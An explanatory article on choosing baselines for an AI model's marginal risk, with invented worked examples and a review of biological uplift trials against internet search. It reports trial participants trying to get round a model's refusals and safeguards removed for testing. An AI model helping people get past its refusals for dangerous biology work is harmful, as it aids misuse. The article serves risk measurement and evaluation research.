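# Choosing the baseline for estimates of the risk an AI model adds

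## What does it mean to say that an AI model adds risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually try to estimate, before releasing one, how much harm the release could lead to. Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that can talk a beginner through a dangerous task, such as growing a harmful virus. Some people could manage the task without it, using textbooks and a search engine, or a model that another company released last year. The claim that the new model "adds" risk has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to compare it with, and people who estimate AI risk use at least seven different comparisons.

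### The subtraction

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *Absolute risk* is the total amount of it with the model in the world. *Marginal risk*, or added risk, is what remains after subtracting the risk in some other world that lacks the model. That other world, or the set of tools people would have in it, is the *baseline*:

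$$\text{added risk} = \text{risk with the model} - \text{risk under the baseline}$$

Suppose the chance of a particular attack in a given year is 1.0% in a world with no useful AI, 1.4% with the models already available, and 1.5% once the new model is released. The absolute risk is then 1.5%. The added risk can correctly be given as 0.5 percentage points if the baseline is a world with no useful AI, or as 0.1 points if the baseline is the models already available.

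Added risk can also be zero or negative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a human–AI pair evaluates bids for a contract, and compares it with a pair of humans doing the same job. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower for the human–AI pair. With so few cases, a gap of that size is hard to distinguish from zero, so "no worse" is a safer reading than the paper's "slightly better".

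The risk "with the model" needs as much care as the baseline. Developers use *safeguards* to limit a model's misuse or theft, such as trained refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's files. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that mature safety-critical industries separate inherent risk, the level before such measures, from residual risk, the level after them. For this purpose, a model that refuses to discuss viruses and a copy trained to stop refusing are two different models. The distinction matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the learned numbers that turn an input into an output) anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily than from one that runs only on its developer's servers, as Bengio and colleagues point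 out, and nobody can recall the copies. A laboratory that plans to publish a model's parameters should therefore use the model without its safeguards in the formula.

The argument over open-weight models also spread the term "marginal risk", although nuclear energy and transport already had versions of the concept. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues) proposed judging open models by the misuse risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk (risk that would not exist without the release) open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

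### Uplift

Much of the evidence about added risk comes from measurements of *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs on a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with the model. Researchers typically give one group of volunteers the model and another group something else, then compare the results. Uplift is narrower than risk, because a trial can show that beginners get further with a model but not how many people want to carry out an attack.

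Uplift is also measured against a baseline, which may differ from the one used for marginal risk. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines marginal risk as risk beyond that "already posed by existing models or other technologies". It defines an uplift study as a comparison with a relevant baseline, "such as internet access without AI use", and adds that such a study measures the model's marginal contribution. If earlier models were already helpful, these are different quantities, because uplift measured against internet search includes help that the older models could already give.

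Organisations also disagree on what uplift is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic concentrates on weapons risks but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, when it uses the word, means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next. The same paper observes that many of the capability levels at which developers promise extra precautions do not specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends recording several well-defined measures of success at key points in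 a laboratory procedure.

### The baselines in use

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI: attackers have every other tool but no useful model | How much danger does AI add altogether? |
| Internet search | What can a person do with the model that they could not do with a browser? |
| Tools of a past date, such as 2023 | How much more dangerous have things become since then? |
| The developer's previous model | What does the upgrade add? |
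| Existing open-weight models | What does the model add to tools that nobody can withdraw? |
| A competitor's product | Would someone intent on harm gain anything by picking this model over the rival's? |
| Human experts | Can the model do what a trained specialist can do? |

People who build numerical models of risk usually choose a no-AI baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers break an attack scenario into parameters and estimate each one as if language models did not exist, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. They then estimate what language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for cyberattacks, and defines marginal risk as the risk that appears when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This estimate covers AI as a class of tools,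 so it does not show how much of the risk comes from one company's latest release.

This baseline makes no difference for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The methodology paper says these scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense. In a world without AI, no AI system can escape anyone's control, so there is no risk to subtract, and added risk equals absolute risk.

Unlike the other comparisons in the table, the comparison with human experts sets a model's performance against a person's and leaves out what an attacker could otherwise obtain. A model that matches a virologist might add little for a state weapons programme that employs virologists, while one that falls well short might still add a great deal for somebody who knows none. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, also reviewed 113 human baselines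 and judged the methods neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort the choices into just two groups. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and their example is a world with only 2023-level technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The label "pre-AI" fits 2023 only loosely, because people could already get the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model that year. The division is still useful, because most disputes about baselines are about whether to count other AI models at all.

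### Why compare at all?

Older industries do without subtracting a baseline, or at least can set limits on total risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite limits from two of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

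Limits like these rely on counts of past failures, such as how often a valve sticks, from which engineers can estimate the risk of a larger failure. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, contrasts this with AI, where risk estimates are mostly qualitative and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts because historical data are lacking. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the difficulty using the economist Frank Knight's 1921 concept of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. With advanced AI, they may not even be able to complete the list. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly recommends starting from a limited set of scenarios, and notes that developers commonly use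 a model's capabilities as a proxy for its risk.

A comparison gets round part of the problem, and a little algebra shows which part. Take one route to harm and write its risk as

$$R = N \times p \times q \times H$$

where *N* is the number of people who try in a year, *p* is the chance that one of them gets through the laboratory work, *q* is the chance that the rest of the plan then succeeds, and *H* is the harm if it does. Nobody knows *N* or *q* at all well. But suppose the model changes only *p*, from *p₀* to *p₁*. Then

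$$\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

and the unknowns have cancelled. A trial can estimate the right-hand side, at least for a harmless stand-in task and so long as somebody in the comparison group succeeds. "This model doubles the risk along this route" is then a claim that evidence could support while the risk itself stays unknown.

Subtraction achieves less. The difference is

$$R_1 - R_0 = N \times q \times H \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

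which drops every route to harm that the model does not affect but keeps *N*, *q* and *H*. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, write that marginal risk is in general easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. That seems right, but the supporting footnote speaks of "relative risk", and the argument is at its strongest for ratios. Anyone who wants the added risk in expected deaths per year still has to supply the numbers nobody knows. The cancellation also fails if the model changes more than one factor, for instance by encouraging more people to try.

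A comparison doesn't show the absolute level of risk. The ratio is the same whether a risk doubles from one in a million or from one in a hundred, and an increase of 0.1 percentage points is the same difference whether the baseline is 1.4% or 14%. A comparison also assumes, without testing, that the baseline is safe. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend comparing a new system with the one it replaces when ground truth (a record of the right answers) is missing, and they mention that it is often missing for long-standing systems that people deem safe by convention. In the case of the contract bids, two human assessors could agree with each other and be wrong, and a human–AI pair that was wrong just as consistently would pass the test.

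European transport regulators deliberately use this kind of comparison. Their GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one, because the total risk does not rise if the new one is no worse. But AI models mostly do not replace each other. A new model is added to those already in circulation, so it can raise the total risk even if it is no worse than its predecessors.

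### One release, or the whole field

People ask for estimates of added risk for two purposes, and the purposes call for different baselines.

In the invented example, the risk is 1.0% with no AI, 1.4% with the existing models, and 1.5% with the new model as well. A laboratory deciding whether to release the new model needs to know how much its decision changes the risk. The other models will exist even if it holds this one back, so the relevant figure is 0.1 points. The 0.5-point difference from the no-AI baseline includes 0.4 points that would remain if the laboratory cancelled the release.

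A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs the total risk, 1.5%, because it has to prepare for an attack whichever model the attacker used. If it also wants to know how much of that risk is due to AI, it needs the 0.5 points. The laboratory's figure of 0.1 points would lead it to badly underestimate both.

An answer to one of these questions can mislead people who take it as an answer to the other. If four more laboratories each release a model that adds 0.1 points, the risk reaches 1.9%, nearly double the figure without AI, yet each laboratory can accurately report a small addition. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which each model's added risk looks acceptable while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive open-weight releases. Developers have tried both baselines fixed at a past date and rolling baselines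 that include each new release, and the two approaches have different drawbacks.

Keeping the two purposes apart does not fully solve the problem, because the state of the field results from many release decisions. Each laboratory in the example may have judged its own 0.1 points correctly, but nobody decided that 1.9% was acceptable. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. AI developers choose their own baselines, and Alaga and Chen reviewed the developers' published safety policies and found them inconsistent even in specifying which kind of baseline they used.

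## How far can the choice of baseline change the answer?

The choice of baseline can change the answer by a factor of several hundred, even when everyone agrees on how capable each model is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people or groups a year seriously attempt some kind of attack. Each attempt has a 0.10% chance of success if the attacker has no AI, and a 0.20% chance with today's web search, because search engines now show AI-written summaries. The chance is 0.999% with the best open-weight model and 1.00% with a new model a laboratory is about to release.

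If all 20 use the new model, they succeed 0.2 times a year on average, or once every five years. How much of that the new model adds depends on the row of the table:

| Baseline | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Added by the new model | Risk with the model ÷ risk under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 10 |
| Today's web search | 0.20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 5 |
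| Best open-weight model | 0.999% | 0.1998 | 0.0002 | 1.001 |

The model leads to one extra success every five or six years compared with no AI, but one every 5,000 years compared with the open-weight model. The added risk is therefore 900 times as high with no AI as the baseline.

The factor of 900 doesn't depend on the number of attempts, which cancels out of any ratio of this kind. The factor is so large because the example assumes that the open-weight model very nearly matches the new one. With an open-weight model at 0.9%, the new model would add 0.02 successes a year and the factor would fall to 9. At 0.5%, the factor would be less than 2. The example also covers only one year and one release, and the gap between models changes with both.

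### When only some attackers would switch

The figure of 0.0002 is based on the assumption that all 20 attackers would use the open-weight model if the laboratory withheld the new one. Switching to another model or tool in this way is called *substitution*. Some attackers might not switch because, as Williams and colleagues suggest, they may not have heard of the open-weight model or may struggle to run it.

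Suppose that 60% of the attackers (12 of them) would use the open-weight model, and the other 40% (8 of them) would fall back on web search. The new model then adds

$$12 \times (1.00\% - 0.999\%) + 8 \times (1.00\% - 0.20\%) = 0.00012 + 0.064 \approx 0.064$$

successes a year. That is some 320 times the figure for full substitution, and nearly all of it comes from the eight people who would not switch. If *s* is the share who would, the general formula for this example is

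$$\text{added successes} = 0.0002\,s + 0.16\,(1 - s)$$

The share of attackers who would switch can matter more than the measured capability gap. If the laboratory has misjudged the gap by a factor of ten, and the open-weight model's true figure is 0.99%, the added risk at 60% switching rises only from 0.064 to 0.065. If the laboratory has the gap right but 90% would really switch, the added risk drops to 0.016, a quarter of the earlier figure. In this example, if one attacker in 800 failed to switch, that attacker would contribute about as much added risk as the other 799 together. Benchmarks can help to estimate the gap, but they don't measure how would-be attackers choose their tools.

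The people who fail to switch may also be worse at everything else, which would weaken this conclusion. If the eight non-switchers were only a quarter as likely to succeed with any given tool, their contribution would fall from 0.064 to 0.016. The share of attackers who switch also matters much less when the open-weight model is well behind. If that model is at 0.5%, the added risk is between 0.10 and 0.16 whatever the attackers do.

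### Ratios and differences can disagree

The baselines rank in the same order in the last two columns of the table. This is always true when only the baseline varies, because the risk with the model stays the same and a higher baseline shrinks both the difference and the ratio. When the risk with the model also varies, as it can between different cases, the difference and the ratio can rank the cases differently.

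In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year on each of two routes to harm. A model raises the chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01% on route A, and from 2% to 3% on route B. The chance rises by a factor of 10 on A and 1.5 on B, but the model adds about 110 times as many successes on B (0.2 a year, compared with 0.0018 on A). A laboratory that ranked the routes by ratio would put its effort into A, which would be the wrong choice by number of added successes. It could still be the right choice if successes on A were much deadlier. If each killed a thousand times as many people as a success on B, the model would add more expected deaths on A.

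The same reversal appears in published estimates. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much yearly cybercrime damage a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it. For simple, widely available malware, they add 7.2 billion dollars to a no-AI baseline of 40 billion, an increase of 18%. For ransomware against large organisations, they add 12 billion to a baseline of 100 billion, an increase of 12%. Malware has the larger percentage increase, but ransomware has the larger increase in dollars. The figures are their own illustrative assumptions, not measurements, but the arithmetic would work the same way with better figures.

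Their estimate also shows how uncertainty about the baseline's level affects the answer, even when people agree on which baseline to use. In their central case, cybercrime without AI causes about 500 billion dollars of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The damage that AI adds therefore ranges from 13.6 to 135.8 billion dollars. The ratio of damage with AI to damage without it stays at about 1.14 only because they assume that AI increases damage by a fixed proportion.

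### Small gaps and noisy scores

No experiment could find the gap between 0.999% and 1.00%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a gap between two models:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{variance}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

The variance is of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 1 point would take nine times as many.

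For the invented attacks, the formula gives roughly 1,500 attempts with each tool to distinguish the new model from web search, and more than 1.5 billion with each to distinguish it from the open-weight model. No test of practical size could measure an added risk of 0.0002, so that figure would have to come from an assumption or from subtracting two scores whose errors are much larger than the difference between them.

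*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of these errors. A language model may answer the same question differently from run to run, and an equally good set of questions might have suited one model better. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Luck in the choice of questions alone typically moves such a score by about 5, so a difference of 2 is not reliable evidence that the second model is better. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models' scores need to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

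Tests of dangerous capabilities can be much smaller. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They give an interval of roughly 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5's success rate. The threefold difference in completed runs could be luck, since by a standard exact test, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

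But a gap that nobody can distinguish from zero may not be zero. Suppose testing had shown only that the open-weight model's chance of success was between 0.80% and 1.00%. Even with full substitution, the new model might then add between 0 and 0.04 successes a year, and 0.04 is 200 times the original 0.0002. It is easy to get "no significant difference" from a small test, which suits a laboratory that wants to show its model adds nothing to those already available. The upper end of the range is more informative than whether the difference is significant.

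### What a test of success leaves out

Every calculation with the 20 attackers has so far let the tools change only the chance of success. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use allows three things to change:

$$\text{added harm} = N_1 p_1 h_1 - N_0 p_0 h_0$$

*N*, *p* and *h* again stand for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, but *p* now covers the whole attempt. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model, and 0 marks the baseline. The choice of baseline determines *N*₀, *p*₀ and *h*₀. Fewer people might try in a world without AI, and those who succeeded might do less damage, but *N*₀ and *h*₀ may already be higher if the baseline includes good open-weight models.

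Return to the comparison with the open-weight model, with full substitution. If the new model is easier to use and prompts a single extra attempt each year, making 21, the added risk becomes

$$21 \times 1.00\% - 20 \times 0.999\% = 0.0102$$

successes a year, which is 51 times the original figure. If the number of attempts stays at 20 but each success does 10% more damage, the added harm is equivalent to 0.0202 successes of the old size, or about 100 times the original figure. Against the no-AI baseline, the extra attempt would only move the answer from 0.18 to 0.19. The neglected inputs therefore matter most when the comparison is with a close rival, where the difference in success is tiny.

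An uplift trial cannot detect either change, because the researchers decide how many people take part and the task is harmless. A near-copy of an existing model might attract nobody new, but the trial provides no evidence about that.

People who build numerical models of risk have to estimate these other inputs separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI could both lead more people to try and let each of them work faster. The result can depend heavily on which inputs are allowed to change, and for whom. In the estimate by Anterola and colleagues for phishing and stolen accounts, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and each success does 10,000 dollars of damage. They assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed,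 which adds 19.2 billion dollars of damage. They leave the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts at 10%. If those also succeeded 12% of the time, the added damage would be 35.2 billion dollars. Anterola and colleagues also hold the damage per success fixed. They warn that fully automated attacks could multiply the number of attempts by orders of magnitude, because the number of human attackers would no longer limit it.

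*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates how much of the change in risk from nine kinds of cyberattack came from each of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage done. No factor dominated across all nine, and one that accounted for most of the change in one scenario could be negligible in another. The paper describes its results as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, not least because language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates.

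Nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The language models' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, while their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Some of this is expected, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, a trial that measures only success gives evidence about a probability, the kind of input on which these experts already agreed most.

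## What do trials against internet search show?

Novices using AI models from 2025 did far better on written and computer-based biology tasks than people who had only internet search. In the largest trial in a physical laboratory, the two groups did about equally well. Two trials of written tasks with 2023 models also found no significant gain. Most of these trials were small, and none compared a model with the kind of search engine people use today.

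### How the trials work

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a control group, which can use the internet, or to a group that can also use one or more AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, which resembles part of a biological attack but is not itself dangerous. Experts or instruments then score the results, and ideally the experts do not know which group produced them.

Random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly between the groups, on average. If volunteers chose their group, the more capable ones might all pick the model, and nobody could tell how much of the gap in scores came from the model.

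The result is an estimate of how much the model changes the chance of success (the ratio *p₁*/*p₀* from earlier) or a score. It applies to people like the volunteers, with the same models and the same amount of time. It doesn't cover the other steps needed to cause harm, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a model helps one volunteer in 50 enormously and the others not at all, the average barely changes, but a real attacker might resemble that one volunteer.

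### The early trials, with 2023 models

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 12 teams of three write plans for an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The average was 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. "Uplift" is an awkward word for a negative result like this, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

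The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added a team with extensive experience with language models but no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest score. Fewer experts scored its plan, which also did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than 0.5 on average. The researchers attributed the team's biology score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. Two other added teams, which had models but little background in either biology or AI, came last and third from last.

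OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each person completed five written research tasks, and experts marked the answers for accuracy out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The biologists' larger gain may not be due to their expertise, because they had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

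None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers who run many tests will find some "significant" differences by luck, so they set a stricter standard for each test. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, so the finding of no significant gain depended partly on how many other things it measured.

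### Trials with 2025 models

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

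According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group in Anthropic's trial had only 8 to 10 people. By the formula in the previous section, a trial with nine people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Anthropic's trial could therefore reliably detect only a very large effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. Few trials compare a new model with earlier ones, although such a comparison gives some evidence of what the new model adds to its predecessors.

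*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They worked alone, without written procedures, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks. Among those with AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to more than doubling it.

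The partial results mostly favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the completion rate was higher in the model group. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the steps are not independent and this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

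So few people finished that the planned tests had little chance of detecting an effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The estimate is also for a single task, and multiplying it across a sequence of tasks could mislead. The same statistical model gives a factor of only 1.32 for completing the three central tasks, whereas multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give 2.9.

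The gain was much larger on tasks that need only a computer. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take much longer over some problems.

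Zhang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that novices were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. The figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is how Zhang and colleagues label the interval. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported result. Accuracy itself therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

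The trial was only partly randomized. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the programming-based exercises, were randomly assigned to groups. The other ten alternated between tasks with and without models. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which make up six of the eight sets, so most of the evidence comes from a few people answering many questions.

### Why the results differ

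| Trial | Models | Did refusals get in the way? | Time per person | What people produced | Gain over internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from summer 2023 | Yes | Up to 80 hours | Attack plans, in teams | None detected |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | For students only | Up to 5 hours | Written answers | Small, not significant |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No, safeguards removed | Up to 2 days | Acquisition plans | Large |
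| Hong and colleagues | Several from mid-2025 | Safety classifiers switched off | Up to 156 hours | Laboratory samples | None detected on the main measure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several from mid-2025 | For few participants | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Answers and computer code | Large |

The age of the models cannot explain why Hong and colleagues got such a different result from Zhang and colleagues, because both teams offered people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The obvious difference is that one study tested laboratory work and the other tested work on a computer, which is also how the 2026 review interprets the two results.

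Observations from the laboratory support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People probably learn how to keep a sample sterile, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from video than from text. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

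A laboratory trial can also fail to find a gain because the tasks are too easy or too hard. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, which left little room for a model to help. Hong and colleagues saw too few successes on their hardest tasks to make a comparison.

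Newer models probably explain some of the difference between RAND's results and Anthropic's, because both trials asked people for written plans and the models were about two years apart. Anthropic presents its result as an update to RAND's, but the trials also differed in safeguards. One of RAND's models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google, while Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards. RAND measured what the models added with safeguards on, so its result can't show what an open-weight copy without safeguards would have added in 2023.

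The amount of time people had does not explain why the trials' results differ. The two longest trials found no gain, and the shorter trials with 2025 models found large gains. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, scores with models kept improving over time on most sets of problems, while internet-only scores barely changed. More time seems to have helped people with models more than people with only the internet, at least on tasks done on a computer.

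Participants also didn't get everything they could out of the models. On one set of questions about laboratory research, the best model alone scored 0.605, compared with 0.422 for novices with models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. That evidence is weak because the researchers did not control how much people used the models, and people who are stuck will ask more questions.

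One exception in the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the models helped partly by finding information. In a virology design exercise, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the internet-only group scored higher than the group with models (0.582 versus 0.534). Zhang and colleagues think giving everyone the paper removed the need to search. The exercise had other problems, though, including an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models.

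### What counts as internet search?

Search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries, and AI has written some of the pages they link to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that a control group can get AI help from both. It adds that people in the control group may use chatbots after hours, or hear about the task from people in the other group.

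Researchers have tried to keep control groups from using AI. OpenAI threatened to disqualify any control participant who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbots on the participants' devices and network, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Zhang and colleagues had people use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. Internet search in these trials is therefore close to the no-AI baseline and differs from what someone gets by opening a browser in 2026.

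Whether that is a flaw depends on the question. Assuming that AI answers help people who see them, the errors run as follows:

| What happens in the trial | Estimate of what AI adds altogether | Estimate of what the model adds to today's search |
|---|---|---|
| Control group sees AI answers in search results | Too low | About right |
| Researchers block AI answers | About right | Too high |
| Control group reads accurate AI-written web pages | Too low | About right |
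| Control group secretly uses a chatbot | Too low | Too low |

Secret use of a chatbot makes both estimates too low because it makes the two groups more alike. Suppose a share *c* of the control group gets the same help as the model group. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - c) \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

If the true success rates are 5% without AI and 17% with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's measured rate rises to 8%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9, and the ratio falls from 3.4 to about 2.1. AI-written pages that contain mistakes could instead widen the gap by lowering the control group's success rate.

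In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 internet-only participants in the laboratory trial admitted to occasional AI use. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. But a survey misses anyone who doesn't admit to using AI, and because only five people in the internet-only group succeeded, one or two hidden cases could matter. If two of the five had succeeded only because of secret AI use, the true internet-only success rate would have been 3.9%, and the ratio would have been about 1.3 in favour of the models instead of 0.79.

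The gap between the groups can also shrink because some people in the model group don't use the model. In OpenAI's trial, a small share of them never used it. OpenAI counted them anyway, reasoning that real attackers might also dismiss AI as a tool. Counting them is reasonable for estimating the average effect of access, but it understates how much the model helps someone who uses it.

### Does "no significant gain" mean "no added risk"?

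A small trial can easily miss a large effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. At their internet group's success rate, that means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial of this size would miss an effect that large about two times in three. Even for a tripling of the odds, the power was only 73%.

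The researchers had planned for higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted 12% and 27%. At the lower rates observed, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to detect a doubling of the odds, by the formula in the previous section. That is five times as many as took part.

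RAND's trial has the same weakness. Its published figures imply a 95% interval for the models' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points on the nine-point scale. An improvement of 0.8 points would be substantial when the average plan scored about 3.5. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the models could not help plan such an attack, which is a stronger claim than data from 12 teams can support.

It would be more useful to decide in advance how large a gain would be worrying, and then check whether the results rule it out. By Hong and colleagues' estimate, a tripling of the success rate on a typical laboratory task is unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible. Somebody who would worry only about a tripling could take some comfort from that. OpenAI makes the related point that standard tests guard mainly against false alarms, although missing a real danger may do far more harm.

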